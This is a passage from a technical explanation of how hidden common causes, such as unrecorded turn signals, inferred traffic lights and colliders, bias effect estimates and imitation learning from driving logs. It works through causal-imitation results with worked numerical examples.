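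Adjusting for an imperfect label removes only part of the bias. In the highway model of the previous section, if a program missed 18% of lit indicators and made no other mistakes, adjusting for its labels would reduce the spurious difference from 56 percentage points to about 23.

A correctly labelled turn signal can still be ambiguous. Chai and colleagues describe truck drivers who use the left indicator to warn the driver behind of oncoming traffic, and the right indicator to show that overtaking is safe. An analyst who assumed the left signal meant the truck was about to move left would misunderstand why both drivers acted as they did.

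### Inferring signals from motion

Yan and colleagues repaired the Waymo data without going back to the video. Their method infers each signal's color from how vehicles near the stop line move in the second before and the second after a given moment. If they are speeding up or crossing fairly fast, the light is probably green, and if they are braking hard or standing still, it is probably red. It then chooses the best match among the combinations of green lights that American signal controllers normally allow, and removes unrealistically short phases.

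This filled in all the missing states and cut the share of scenes with apparent red-light running from 15.7% to 2.9%. Yan and colleagues couldn't check the results against true signal states in the Waymo data, so they also simulated a junction in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where they knew the state of every light. The method was right 96% to 98% of the time in the simulation, although they had tuned its thresholds on the same simulation.

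This repair can mislead someone studying the effects of actions, because the inferred signal depends partly on the actions and outcomes being studied, including what drivers did after the moment the signal describes.

If a driver really does run a red light, the method may change the recorded red to green. A single vehicle crossing the stop line at speed has a confidence score of 1, which is just enough to trigger the change unless evidence from the other approaches outweighs it. The corrected data may then show an ordinary driver with a green light, and a study of what happens after red-light running would lose the cases it needs. The fall to 2.9% doesn't show that the method avoids this error, because Yan and colleagues designed it so that most vehicles would not run red lights. A method that changed every light to suit the traffic would bring the figure down to zero.

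An inferred signal can also make an effect appear where none exists. Imagine that the signals at a junction have failed. In 400 encounters, a northbound driver and an eastbound driver each toss a coin to decide whether to go or wait, and each of the four combinations occurs 100 times. A crude algorithm designed for working signals labels whichever driver went as having had the green light. If both went or both waited, it picks one of them at random.

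| Inferred green light | Northbound driver | Encounters | Eastbound driver waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northbound | Went | 150 | 100 (67%) |
| Northbound | Waited | 50 | 50 (100%) |
| Eastbound | Went | 50 | 0 (0%) |
| Eastbound | Waited | 150 | 50 (33%) |

Whichever light the algorithm inferred, the eastbound driver seems 33 percentage points less likely to wait when the northbound driver goes. But neither driver influenced the other, and an analyst who ignored the inferred light would correctly find no effect. The back-door criterion rules out adjusting for the inferred light because the northbound driver's action influences it.

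The repaired data still has uses. Simulations of plausible traffic, for example, probably benefit from signals that match how vehicles move. An analyst studying two particular drivers could infer the signal from everyone else's movements, which would reduce the circularity but not always remove it, since drivers react to one another. Recording the signal directly is safer. Schicktanz, Klitzke and colleagues did this for *The DLR Urban Traffic Dataset (DLR-UT)* at a junction in Braunschweig, Germany, where the traffic-light system logged all 30 signals every second.

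### Horns, grip and eye contact

Recordings omit lights and other things that drivers respond to. Each item below could plausibly influence both an action and its outcome.

| Often unrecorded | Possible influence on the action | Possible influence on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A horn from a third vehicle | The driver brakes | Other drivers brake too |
| Poor road grip | The driver slows down | Cars take longer to stop |
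| Fog or low sun | The driver leaves a larger gap | Other drivers notice hazards later |
| Eye contact or a wave | The driver goes first | The pedestrian who waved stays on the kerb |

Driving datasets can record some of these causes. Schicktanz and colleagues' dataset covers a full day and about 32,000 road users, with measurements of rain, visibility, road temperature and the depth of water on the road. None of the ten other datasets in their comparison has weather or road-condition data. But the water sensor measures only one spot in the south-east of the junction, and Schicktanz and colleagues warn against applying its readings to the rest.

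Other researchers collect data only in good weather. Krajewski and colleagues flew only on sunny, windless days, and Han and colleagues recorded on two sunny mornings. This prevents rain from confounding comparisons within the data, but it also leaves no data on how an action works in the rain.

A missing variable does not prove that there is a bias. For indicators, the size of any bias depends partly on how often drivers signal, which has been measured in the Gothenburg counts and in Chai and colleagues' test images. About 5% of vehicles in those images had an indicator or hazard lights on. The size also depends on how often the driver behind slows because of the light, which neither source measures.

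## Which missing variables cause the error

Every driving log omits many variables, such as the driver's mood and the song on the radio, but most of these omissions are harmless. An omitted variable biases a naive regression only if it influences the action and is also linked to the outcome other than through the action.

### Impatience, debris and the indicator

*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) sorts variables by whether adding them to a regression reduces its bias, increases it or leaves it unchanged. Three variables from the highway example show why leaving out a variable causes bias only in some cases.

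| Omitted variable | Influences the follower's slowing | Linked to the lane change by another route | Result of omitting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower's impatience | Yes | No | No bias |
| Debris in the lead car's lane | No | Yes | No bias, but a noisier estimate |
| Lead car's indicator | Yes | Yes | Bias |

Suppose impatience affects only how readily a follower slows. It then influences lead drivers only through the action itself, which is whether the follower slows. This helps the analyst, because impatience makes followers act differently for reasons unrelated to what lead drivers are planning, much as a lottery would. If impatient followers also flash their headlights, however, impatience can affect the lane change through the flashing too, and it belongs in the bottom row.

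Debris that only the lead driver can see causes lane changes equally often whether or not the follower slows. The average difference in lane changes between when the follower slows and when it doesn't is still correct, but measuring it takes more data. Cinelli and colleagues note that recording such a variable can make the estimate more precise, while recording impatience can make it less precise because it leaves less variation in the action to compare. If the follower also sees the debris and slows for it, the debris is a hidden common cause of the slowing and the lane change.

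The lead driver's decision causes both the indicator light and the lane change, so the back-door path between the follower's action A and the outcome Y is A ← light ← decision → Y. Recording the light blocks this path, even though the light is not itself a common cause. A camera that reads indicators is therefore enough, provided that followers learn of the decision only from the light. If a follower also sees the lead driver glance over a shoulder, another path stays open.

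### When position and speed reveal the light

Omitting the lead driver's indicator light does no harm if the rest of the log already contains its information. Suppose lead drivers indicate exactly when they come within 40 metres of a slower truck. The recorded positions then determine whether the light was on, so comparing encounters with the same positions also holds the light fixed. Followers must still sometimes slow down and sometimes not in each situation, which can happen because their patience varies.

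Etesami and Geiger prove a general version. If the record is a one-to-one function of the true state, an estimate from the log gives the exact effect of the action. Otherwise, the error of their estimate is at most the information that the true state adds about the outcome once the action and the record are known.

A record that merely predicts the light well is much less useful. In the noisy highway model, where slowing has no effect, suppose the light is on in 90% of encounters where the lead car is closing on a truck and in 5% of the others. Adjusting for the truck reduces the spurious difference from 56 percentage points to 27. When there is no truck, about a third of the followers who slow have seen a light, compared with fewer than one in a hundred of those who don't, and a record of the truck doesn't show this difference.

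### How recording more can hurt

Adjusting for an extra variable can create a bias where there was none. Ding, VanderWeele and Robins (2017), in *Instrumental variables as bias amplifiers with general outcome and confounding*, show that the belief that it is safest to record everything and adjust for all of it can be wrong. They report that this belief has had a large influence on applied research.

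This can happen with a collider, a variable that two others influence. Suppose a roadside microphone marks an encounter as loud if the follower is impatient and revs the engine, if the lead car runs over debris, or if both happen. Neither driver can hear the other's car. Half the followers are impatient and half the lead cars meet debris, independently of each other. Patient followers slow 80% of the time and impatient ones 20%. Lead drivers change lane 80% of the time if they meet debris and 20% otherwise, whatever the follower does. The expected counts for 400 encounters are as follows.

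| | Follower slows | Lane changes among these | Follower doesn't slow | Lane changes among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud (300) | 120 | 84 (70%) | 180 | 96 (53%) |
| Quiet (100) | 80 | 16 (20%) | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| All (400) | 200 | 100 (50%) | 200 | 100 (50%) |

An analyst who ignores the microphone correctly finds no effect, but one who compares loud encounters only with other loud ones and quiet encounters only with other quiet ones, then averages over the two groups, wrongly finds that slowing raises the lane-change rate by 12.5 percentage points.

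In a loud encounter, a follower who slows is probably patient, so the noise probably came from debris. Textbooks call this inference "explaining away". A lead driver who has met debris tends to change lane. Adjusting for the noise therefore opens the path A ← impatience → noise ← debris → Y, which is otherwise closed. The noise comes before the slowing, so anyone who adjusts for everything recorded before the action would adjust for the noise.

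Ding and Miratrix (2014), in *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, studied this pattern in linear models and found that its bias tends to be small compared with that of an ordinary common cause. They conclude that adjusting for a doubtful variable is usually better. Here, even these strong links produce only 12.5 points of bias, compared with 56 for the missing light, which is consistent with their finding.

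The error can be large. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) trained simulated four-legged robots to copy a demonstrator through a maze. The robots had a compass whose reading depended on the demonstrator's orientation and on a hidden wind. The wind also made the goal harder to reach. Robots trained with four standard methods that used the compass never reached the goal once the wind had changed. Robots trained with the same methods but without the compass reached it in 74% to 91% of attempts in the medium-sized maze.

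Collecting a log sometimes conditions on a collider before any analysis begins. Road-safety researchers often have records only of drivers in severe accidents, and estimate the effect of alcohol by comparing drivers who were at fault with those who weren't. Speed and driving errors both make a severe accident more likely, so among drivers who had one, those who were speeding are less likely to have made an error than they would otherwise be. Alcohol encourages speeding, so its link with errors looks weaker than it is.

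Dufournet (2018), in *Magnitude of selection bias in road safety epidemiology, a primer*, calculated that the true odds ratio could be up to five times larger or smaller than the one such records give. If a drug made people drive more slowly, the records could even make it appear to raise risk when it actually lowered it. These figures come from assumed strengths of influence, not accident data. Engineers who study only the clips that a car saves after hard braking or a collision face a similar problem.

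### Mediators and amplifiers

A mediator is a variable through which the action affects the outcome. If slowing opens a gap and lead drivers pull into gaps, comparing only encounters with the same gap hides the effect of slowing on whether they pull in.

When a log records a variable and the action at the same moment, it can be hard to tell whether the variable is a mediator or a common cause. *Principles of confounder selection* (VanderWeele, 2019) gives the example of exercise and body mass index, each of which affects the other over time. Braking and the gap between two cars also affect each other, because drivers brake when the gap is short and braking then lengthens it. VanderWeele suggests using a measurement from before the action. In a frame-by-frame recording such as highD, an analyst can use the gap from just before the following car began to slow.

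Omitting impatience is harmless, but adjusting for it can increase the error when the light is missing from the data. Suppose half the followers in the noisy highway model are patient and slow in 98% of encounters with a lit indicator and 18% of the others, while the impatient half slow in 82% and 2%. Adjusting for impatience raises the spurious difference from 56 points to 59. The adjustment removes variation in slowing that is unrelated to the light, so the remaining variation is more closely tied to the light. Cinelli and colleagues call this bias amplification.

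### Errors that look similar

Several other problems can make a log misleading in ways that resemble a hidden common cause. They need different remedies.

| Problem | More data of the same kind | A better sensor | Randomised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden common cause | No help | Helps if it blocks the back-door path | Remove the error |
| Reliance on an irrelevant recorded signal | Helps if it includes enough exceptions | No help if the log already shows the real cause | Help by breaking the link between signal and action |
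| Outcome began before the logged action | No help | Helps if it shows when the outcome began | Remove the error |
| Action too rare in the log | Helps unless the action never occurs | No help | Help |
| Conditions changed after logging | No help | Helps if it records what changed | Help if done in the new conditions |
| Sensor noise | Averages out random errors in a measured outcome, but not mislabelled actions | Helps | Help if the log keeps the commanded action |

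### The dashboard brake light

The best-known of these problems comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). It describes a hypothetical imitator, an agent trained to reproduce a demonstrator's actions, whose camera shows the road and the dashboard. A lamp on the dashboard lights up whenever the driver brakes. Because braking usually lasts a while, the lamp predicts very well whether the driver will be braking a moment later, and the imitator learns to brake when the lamp is on. When it drives, it fails to brake for a pedestrian because the lamp is off. An identical network with the dashboard masked drives well.

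De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on two simple control tasks and three Atari games by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the imitators' input. In Pong, it appeared as a digit on the screen. Imitators given the digit predicted the demonstrator's moves in held-out recordings better than imitators without it, but scored lower when they played. De Haan and colleagues also cite results by Dequan Wang and colleagues on driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Imitators given their car's past path predicted held-out driving better, but averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for imitators without it, although both figures varied widely.

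In these failures, as in the highway error, a strong correlation in the log misleads an agent that performs well on held-out data. But the lamp and the pedestrian are both in the picture. Etesami and Geiger point out that de Haan's imitator has at least as much information as the demonstrator did, whereas the drone records less than the follower sees. The tasks also differ, because the imitator must identify what caused the driver to brake, while the highway regression is supposed to estimate the effects of slowing.

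Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute that the lamp example is a causal problem. When the log records everything relevant, they argue, an imitator with unlimited data covering every situation will learn the demonstrator's policy. The data would include enough cases where the lamp was on and the driver released the brake because the road was clear. On their account, the imitator fails because it has too little data or too limited a model, and its mistakes then affect its later inputs. They agree that an unobserved common cause would do harm even with unlimited data.

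De Haan's experiments only partly settle this. In some tasks, imitators that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as imitators that didn't. In others, they did worse with every amount tried. The failures in those other tasks could still be due to a shortage of unusual cases, since a competent demonstrator rarely provides them.

If the driver can see a hazard that the camera can't, no amount of the same footage will show the imitator what the driver was reacting to. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard as a hidden cause of both the braking and the lamp.

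De Haan and colleagues addressed the problem by training one network that could work with any subset of its inputs, then letting it act with different subsets and keeping the one that earned the most reward. In the two control tasks, this method found the right inputs after tens of attempts. Hiding the misleading signal is less reliable. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a drone controller that copied its own last velocity command. When the designers withheld the command, the controller relied on the measured velocity instead. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, call these failures "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem".

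### Timing, rarity, changed conditions and noise

Reverse influence can come from the way a log dates events. Suppose it dates a lane change from the moment the lead car's wheels cross the marking. The car may have begun to drift a second earlier, and the follower may have slowed in response. The log then shows the slowing before the lane change, although the lane change began first. If the log includes the lead car's sideways position before the slowing, an analyst can treat the early drift as a recorded common cause and adjust for it. The positions in highD should be precise enough for that.

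Estimates for rare actions are uncertain. In the noisy highway model, the light is on and the follower keeps going in 3% of encounters. If the log recorded the light, 200 encounters would include about six such cases, and the estimated lane-change rate of 80% would have a standard error of 16 percentage points. With 2,000 encounters, the standard error would be 5 points. More data doesn't reduce the error caused by leaving the light out of the log. It also wouldn't help estimate the lane-change rate for these cases if followers never kept going when the light was on.

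Even when no hidden common cause biases an estimate, it can be wrong under different conditions. If engineers randomised slowing on the model highway, they would find a lane-change rate of 27.5% whether or not the follower slowed. That estimate would be correct for the model highway, but on another road, where lead drivers signal in half of encounters instead of 30%, the rate would be 42.5%.

The two problems can also combine, as a calculation by Tagor and colleagues shows. A traveller chooses between an exposed route, which succeeds only in calm weather, and a sheltered route, which succeeds 75% of the time. In the log, the wind blows a quarter of the time, so the exposed route also succeeds 75% of the time. An imitator that follows a wind-deflected compass succeeds 69% of the time under these conditions, a loss small enough to miss in testing. When the wind blows three quarters of the time,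 its success rate falls to 40%, while an imitator that ignores the compass and always takes the sheltered route still succeeds 75% of the time. Tagor and colleagues prove that reweighting the logged situations, a common remedy for changed conditions, would leave the first imitator following the compass.

Plain sensor noise usually shrinks measured effects rather than creating false ones. Suppose followers slow at random half the time, and slowing raises the lane-change rate by 24 points. If software mislabels a tenth of the slowings and a tenth of the non-slowings, the measured effect is about 19 points. If slowing had no effect, the measured effect would still be zero. But noise in a recorded common cause leaves behind some of the bias from that cause, as with the imperfect indicator labels in the previous section.

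### Judging a given log

To check a log for hidden common causes, an analyst can start by listing what the demonstrator perceives or feels, since most things that influence a driver's action do so through perception or feeling. The analyst then strikes out whatever the log recorded accurately before the action and asks whether each remaining item is linked to the outcome by a route other than the action. For a follower in highD, part of the list might look like this.

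| What the follower perceived or felt | Recorded before the slowing? | Another route to the lane change? |
|---|---|---|
| Lead car's speed and distance | Yes | Struck out |
| Lead car's indicator | No | Yes, through the lead driver's decision |
| Sign for roadworks beyond the frame | No | Yes, if the lead driver saw it too |
| Being late for work | No | Only if the follower also tailgates or flashes headlights |
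| Song on the radio | No | No |

The list can miss conditions that can change the recorded action without influencing the driver's decisions. If the log measures braking by how quickly the car loses speed, a slippery road changes the recorded action even if the driver hasn't noticed the ice. The analyst should either add such conditions to the list or use the position of the brake pedal as the action.

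VanderWeele recommends adjusting for every logged variable from before the action that influences the action, the outcome or both, except any known to affect the outcome only through the action. The rule also includes proxies for an unrecorded common cause, though these usually reduce the bias without removing it. In the examples above, it includes debris and excludes impatience and the microphone's noise label.

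The last column of the table depends on judgement, and two engineers may disagree about whether a hurried follower affects a lead driver in some other way. The list is much easier to complete when the demonstrator was a computer program. If the log contains every input the program used and records the command it issued as the action, the only possible entries are random numbers the program drew.

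## Copying a driver who could see more

Developers can train an automated car to imitate a logged driver without estimating the effects of the driver's actions. The imitator learns from the log how often the driver took each action in each recorded state, then acts in the same proportions. It never regresses outcomes on actions, so it can't treat a correlation between them as an effect. Imitation also doesn't require a score for how well somebody drove, which is hard to define and rarely included in driving logs.

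A car that imitates a good driver will drive as well as the driver if it has all the information the driver used. But if the driver was watching an indicator that the log lacks, the car can take each action in exactly the proportions recorded in the log and still drive badly.

### An exact copy that scores half

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, show this with a tiny model of drone footage. The recorded state S stands for the positions and speeds of two cars, the action A for the following driver's acceleration, and the hidden common cause U for the tail light of the car in front. Y is a score for the driving, which nobody logs. Every variable is 0 or 1, and a ⊕ b is 1 if a and b differ and 0 if they are the same. With S and N as independent fair coins, the model is

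$$U = S \oplus N, \qquad A = S \oplus (1-U), \qquad Y = A \oplus S \oplus U.$$

This gives four equally common cases.

| Recorded state S | Light U | Driver's action A | Driver's score | Score for the other action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The driver scores 1 every time. The log has no column for the light, so the driver seems to act at random, choosing each action half the time whether S is 0 or 1. An imitator that copies P(A | S) perfectly therefore chooses at random between the two actions. Its choice is the right one for the light half the time, so it scores 0.5 on average.

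Substituting the first equation into the third gives Y = A ⊕ N, whoever chooses the action. S contains no information about N, so every policy based on S scores 0.5, including always accelerating. Testing the imitator on held-out footage would not reveal a fault, because a 50% forecast of the driver's next action is the best possible from S.

### Slowing as often, but at the wrong times

The same comparison works for any model with two actions. In a recorded state s, the driver takes action 1 with a probability p(s,u) that depends on the hidden cause. The imitator takes it with probability p(s), the average of p(s,u) over the hidden conditions found in that state. Let τ(s,u) be how much action 1, compared with action 0, raises the chance of a good outcome under hidden condition u. The driver's chance of a good outcome then exceeds the imitator's by

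$$\sum_u P(u \mid s)\,\bigl[p(s,u) - p(s)\bigr]\,\tau(s,u).$$

This is a covariance, and it is large if the driver used the hidden cause to identify when the action helps. It is zero if the action helps equally under every hidden condition, even if the hidden condition strongly influences the outcome.

Copying and regression therefore go wrong in different ways. In the noisy highway model, where followers slow in 90% of encounters with a lit indicator and 10% of the others, the regression's estimate of the effect of slowing on lane changes was off by 56 percentage points. An imitator trained on the same log matches the human drivers exactly on two measures. It slows in 34% of encounters, and lead cars change lane in 27.5% of them.

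In 5.6% of encounters, the lead car pulls out in front of a human driver who hasn't slowed. For the imitator, the figure is 18.2% (0.66 × 27.5%), more than three times as high, because the imitator's slowing doesn't depend on the light.

### When a copy is guaranteed to work

Zhang and colleagues give a test, the π-backdoor criterion, for whether an imitator can be sure of matching the demonstrator (π is the usual symbol for a policy). An engineer draws the causal diagram, deletes the arrows that leave the action, and looks for a set Z of recorded variables that blocks every remaining path between the action and the outcome and is available to the imitator before it acts. If such a set exists, the imitator should copy the demonstrator's P(A | Z) and ignore all other variables.

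The tail-light example fails the test because only the light could block the open path A ← U → Y. If the light had no arrow to the score, the recorded state would be enough.

To see why the criterion is sufficient, write the demonstrator's outcomes as

$$P(y) = \sum_{z,a} P(z)\,P(a \mid z)\,P(y \mid z, do(a)).$$

This holds when Z blocks the back-door paths. An imitator that copies P(a | z) leaves the middle term unchanged. The first term doesn't change because Z comes before the action, and the third doesn't change because it describes how the world responds. The imitator's outcomes therefore have the same distribution as the demonstrator's, even if nobody measures the outcome.

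The criterion is also necessary. For any diagram without a suitable set, Zhang and colleagues construct an environment in which every imitator fails. They make each hidden cause along the open path a fair coin and combine each variable's inputs with ⊕. Each coin reaches the outcome by two routes and cancels out, so the demonstrator always gets the same result. An imitator can't see one of the coins, so when it chooses the action, that coin reaches the outcome by only one route and the result becomes a coin toss. In the tail-light example the coin is N, which reaches the score once through the light and once through the driver's response to it.

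An imitator can sometimes copy a driver safely even when the log omits a signal the driver used. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2021) describes a driver who reacts to car horns, which a camera-only log omits. In the paper's model, the horn depends entirely on the traffic in front, behind and to the side. An imitator that sees all three can work out what the driver would have done and scores 1, but without the side camera it scores 0.5.

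### Is the failure contrived?

The coins and ⊕ operations make these examples look contrived, and there is evidence that typical losses are smaller. Kumor and colleagues drew 10,000 random models for each of four causal diagrams with two actions. For one diagram, no imitator is guaranteed to match the demonstrator, but the average outcomes of the imitator and the demonstrator differed by only 0.19%, compared with about 0.04% for imitators whose only error came from sampling.

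The demonstrators in those models were also random, and a random demonstrator usually doesn't use hidden information well, so the covariance above is usually small. Experienced drivers watch indicators because a lit one shows when slowing matters, so their logs are probably closer to the bad case than the random models are.

In *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues consider tasks in which hidden causes of the action may also influence both the reward and the next state. They prove that for any log containing every combination of state and action, there is an environment that fits the log perfectly but in which every policy performs worse than the demonstrator.

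With a single decision, the worst environment is one where an action succeeds only when the demonstrator would have chosen it. Suppose the human followers on the model highway never had a bad outcome. In the worst environment, an imitator that slows at random in 34% of encounters would match their choice, and so succeed, 55% of the time (0.34² + 0.66²). Never slowing would succeed 66% of the time, but no imitator would reach 100%. An imitator would surely do better on real roads, but the log alone isn't enough to prove it.

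An imitator can sometimes match the demonstrator's success rate by choosing actions differently. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the demonstrator succeeds 82% of the time. An imitator that took each action as often as the demonstrator did would succeed only 70% of the time, but one that always took action 0 would succeed 82% of the time. Finding this better policy requires knowing the actions' effects, which in this case can be calculated from the log using front-door adjustment, a method covered in a later section.

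Another approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers the driver's goal and trains the imitator to achieve it. It fails in a similar way. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a driver who responds to a horn that the drone doesn't record. The driver scores 1 in every combination of recorded state and action, so inverse reinforcement learning rates every action as equally good. The resulting imitator averages 0.5.

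### One variable fewer

Zhang and colleagues also tested their criterion on a highway example with a third car on the left. The tail light of the car in front influences the driver's speed and the left-hand driver's braking. The weather, which is hidden, influences the left-hand driver's braking and the score. An imitator can see the speed of the car in front and the left-hand driver's braking.

The criterion permits the imitator to use the first but not the second. Both the light and the weather affect the left-hand driver's braking, which makes it a collider. The human driver's speed was unrelated to the weather, but an imitator that bases its speed on that braking chooses a speed related to the weather.

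Zhang and colleagues measured the distance between each imitator's distribution of scores and the human driver's, where 0 means they are identical. The imitator that used both variables was 0.2937 away, and the one that used only the front car's speed was 0.0018 away.

Much of this test was simulated. Zhang and colleagues list highD, the German drone recordings, among what they call synthetic datasets. highD contains no lights and no driving score, so a model must have supplied both. The result also doesn't solve the original tail-light problem. In the new diagram, the light affects the score only through the driver's own speed, so a perfect copy was possible. The test shows that an unsuitable input can make an imitator fail when it would otherwise succeed.

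### Several decisions in a row

Drivers make many decisions, and an imitator's early mistakes change the situations it meets later. Kumor and colleagues give an example with two hidden coins, each 0 or 1. The driver sees the first coin and sets the first action to match it. A recorded signal then shows whether the two coins differ, and the driver's second action copies that signal. The score is 1 if the two actions differ when the second coin is 1 or match when it is 0, so the driver always scores 1.

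An imitator can see the signal and copy the second action perfectly, but it has to guess the first, and it scores 0.5. This example satisfies an older version of the back-door criterion, designed for estimating the effects of a series of actions. Satisfying that criterion doesn't guarantee successful imitation, because the second action was right only in combination with a first action that the driver chose using information the imitator lacks.

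Kumor and colleagues therefore check the actions from last to first, replacing each one in the diagram with the imitator's version before moving to the previous one. For each action, either the variables chosen for it must block its back-door paths to the outcome, or the action must no longer influence the outcome once the imitator has taken over the later ones. They prove that this sequential criterion is also necessary and sufficient.

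Under the second test, a later action can make up for an earlier one. Suppose a driver hears a horn and moves over, then brakes because of where the car now is. By the time the driver brakes, the vehicle that honked is in the camera's view. An imitator can't get the first move right, but if only the braking and the other vehicle affect the outcome, it can still match the driver by choosing how hard to brake based on that vehicle and ignoring its own position. In the random models with this structure, the sequential method had an average error of 0.04%, compared with 0.26% when using every available variable. Checking each action separately wrongly suggested that no copy could be guaranteed.

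### A light that turns out not to matter

*Learning Human Driving Behaviors with Sequential Causal Imitation Learning* (Ruan and Di, 2022) opens with what looks like another tail-light example. A driver responds to the lights of other vehicles, which the log omits. The driver scores 1 and an imitator scores 0.5, but the missing lights are not the reason for the gap.

In their numbers, the history H and the slipperiness of the road R are fair coins, the recorded state is S = H ⊕ R, and the light U always equals S. The driver's action is

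$$A = H \oplus S \oplus U = H \oplus S \oplus S = H.$$

The light cancels out, so the driver acts only on the history. The score is 1 when A ⊕ R ⊕ S is 0. Since R ⊕ S equals H, the score is 1 exactly when the action matches the history. An imitator that sees only the current state is right half the time, because the slippery-road coin scrambles H and leaves the state with no information about it. Adding a camera that could read the light would only record S twice. Giving the imitator the history would raise its score to 1.

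Ruan and Di's remedy follows this logic. They draw a diagram of driving in which the imitator needs the current state, the previous state and the previous action. They use an adversarial method to train it, in which a second network learns to distinguish the imitator's driving from the human's, and the imitator learns to make them harder to distinguish. The table compares this two-step imitator with others on two tasks. In the first, a simulated car-following task, the demonstrator's score is 1. In the second, which uses NGSIM recordings of US Highway 101, the figures measure how far the imitator's actions are from human drivers', so 0 is a perfect match.

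| Imitator | Car-following score | Highway: acceleration | Highway: turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copying | 0.281 | 0.677 | 0.174 |
| Adversarial, no history | 0.196 | 0.412 | 0.872 |
| Adversarial, two steps | 0.892 | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| Adversarial, three steps | 0.592 | 0.291 | 0.084 |
| Adversarial, with a memory network | 0.238 | 0.088 | 0.313 |

On the highway, the two-step imitator also stayed closest to the human drivers' positions and speeds over 20 seconds.

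These results support giving an imitator a short history, but they are weaker evidence about hidden common causes. NGSIM doesn't record lights, so nobody knows how much they influenced the drivers, and a previous action helps predict the next one for many other reasons. The other cars in the test mostly replayed their recorded paths, with extra braking to avoid collisions. Ruan and Di's guarantee depends on a diagram in which lights influence the score only through the driver's action. In the highway example, a lit indicator also means the lead car is about to move over, so the guarantee would not apply.

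### Treating its own actions as evidence

An imitator can use history to infer a hidden cause that lasts for a while. For example, an indicator usually stays on for several seconds, and what the cars do in the first second gives clues about whether it is on. The best available imitator averages the driver's action over the hidden conditions that remain plausible given those clues. But a log's history includes the past actions of a driver who could see the hidden cause. Once the imitator takes over, the new actions in the history are its own, and they don't provide the same evidence about the cause.

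Suppose followers on the model highway decide once a second whether to slow, and the indicator stays either lit or unlit throughout the encounter. Of the drivers who slow in the first second, 79% have seen a lit indicator and 74% slow again in the next second. Of those who don't slow, 5% have seen a lit indicator and 14% slow in the next second. An imitator that uses its past actions as inputs will learn this pattern, which is accurate for human drivers.

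When the imitator drives, its first action is a guess. If it happens to slow, it carries on as if slowing were a sign that the light is on. If the encounter is long, it settles into behaving as if the light were on in 30% of encounters and as if it were off in the other 70%. These proportions match how often the light is actually on and off, but the imitator's behavior is unrelated to the light in any given encounter, so it settles on the wrong behavior in 42% of them.

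The imitator also gives too little weight to real evidence. Suppose the lead car visibly drifts towards the lane marking in half of the encounters with a lit indicator and in 5% of the others. If the imitator didn't slow at first and then sees the car drift, it slows with probability 36%. If it ignored its own first action, the probability would be 75%. A human who hadn't slowed had probably seen no light, so the drift was more likely to be harmless. The imitator can't see the indicator, so its own failure to slow isn't evidence that the light is off.

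Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues studied this kind of error, called "causal delusion", in *Shaking the foundations* (2021). According to *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, the solution is to learn an interventional policy, which treats the imitator's own past actions as if something outside the system had set them. The imitator then updates on what it observes but not on its own actions.

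One way to do this is to let the imitator drive and ask the demonstrator what they would do in each situation it reaches. The past actions in this new data are the imitator's guesses, which are unrelated to the light, so training no longer teaches it to treat them as evidence about the light. This method requires a demonstrator who can see the hidden state at the time and answer, so it can't be used with a fixed set of drone recordings.

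The dashboard brake light in the previous section also led an imitator to repeat its own actions, but the camera there showed the road, so enough varied data might have corrected the error. On the model highway, more data would only strengthen it. Removing past actions from the inputs isn't always right either, because whether they are useful or misleading depends on the causal diagram. In Ruan and Di's diagram, a driver's last action directly influences the next one, and the imitator needs it as an input to block a back-door path.

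### Noise that the driver can't see either

Disturbances that nobody saw can also make history misleading. For example, a gust lasting several seconds might push a car to the right and add a rightward pull to its recorded steering, even though the driver meant to steer back to the left. An imitator trained on this log learns to steer further right than the driver intended when the car is displaced to the right.

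*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* treats both problems together. It models the recorded action as the driver's intended action plus noise that the driver doesn't see. The intended action may depend on a hidden state that the driver sees. The method assumes that the noise at one moment is independent of the noise k steps earlier, so the history that ends k steps ago can serve as an instrument, which a later section explains. The method also uses that history to infer what it can about the hidden state.

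Over T steps, the demonstrator's total reward exceeds the imitator's by at most

$$T^2(c\,\varepsilon\,\nu + 2\delta).$$

Here ε is the error in fitting the model, ν measures how weak the instrument is, and c depends on the distribution of the noise. δ measures how much the history leaves unknown about the hidden state. More data can reduce ε but not δ, so the bound never guarantees a perfect copy when the driver knew something that can't be inferred from the history.

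In tests on a simulated ticket-pricing task and three simulated walking or running robots, the method earned a higher reward than the other methods tested, and plain copying failed with or without the history. But as the noise lasted longer, the usable history became older and less informative. In the pricing task, when k reached 20 steps, the method did little better than one that ignored the hidden state. Engineers also have to supply k, which they generally can't verify from the data, and assume that the noise simply adds to the action.

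### Restricting the demonstrator

If the demonstrator is a program, its designers can remove the hidden common cause by keeping the program from using information the imitator lacks. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) tried this in CARLA, a driving simulator. They started with a rule-based program that plans from the simulator's exact record of every vehicle, including those hidden from the car's cameras. The imitator is a neural network that learns to copy this program using only cameras and lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances.

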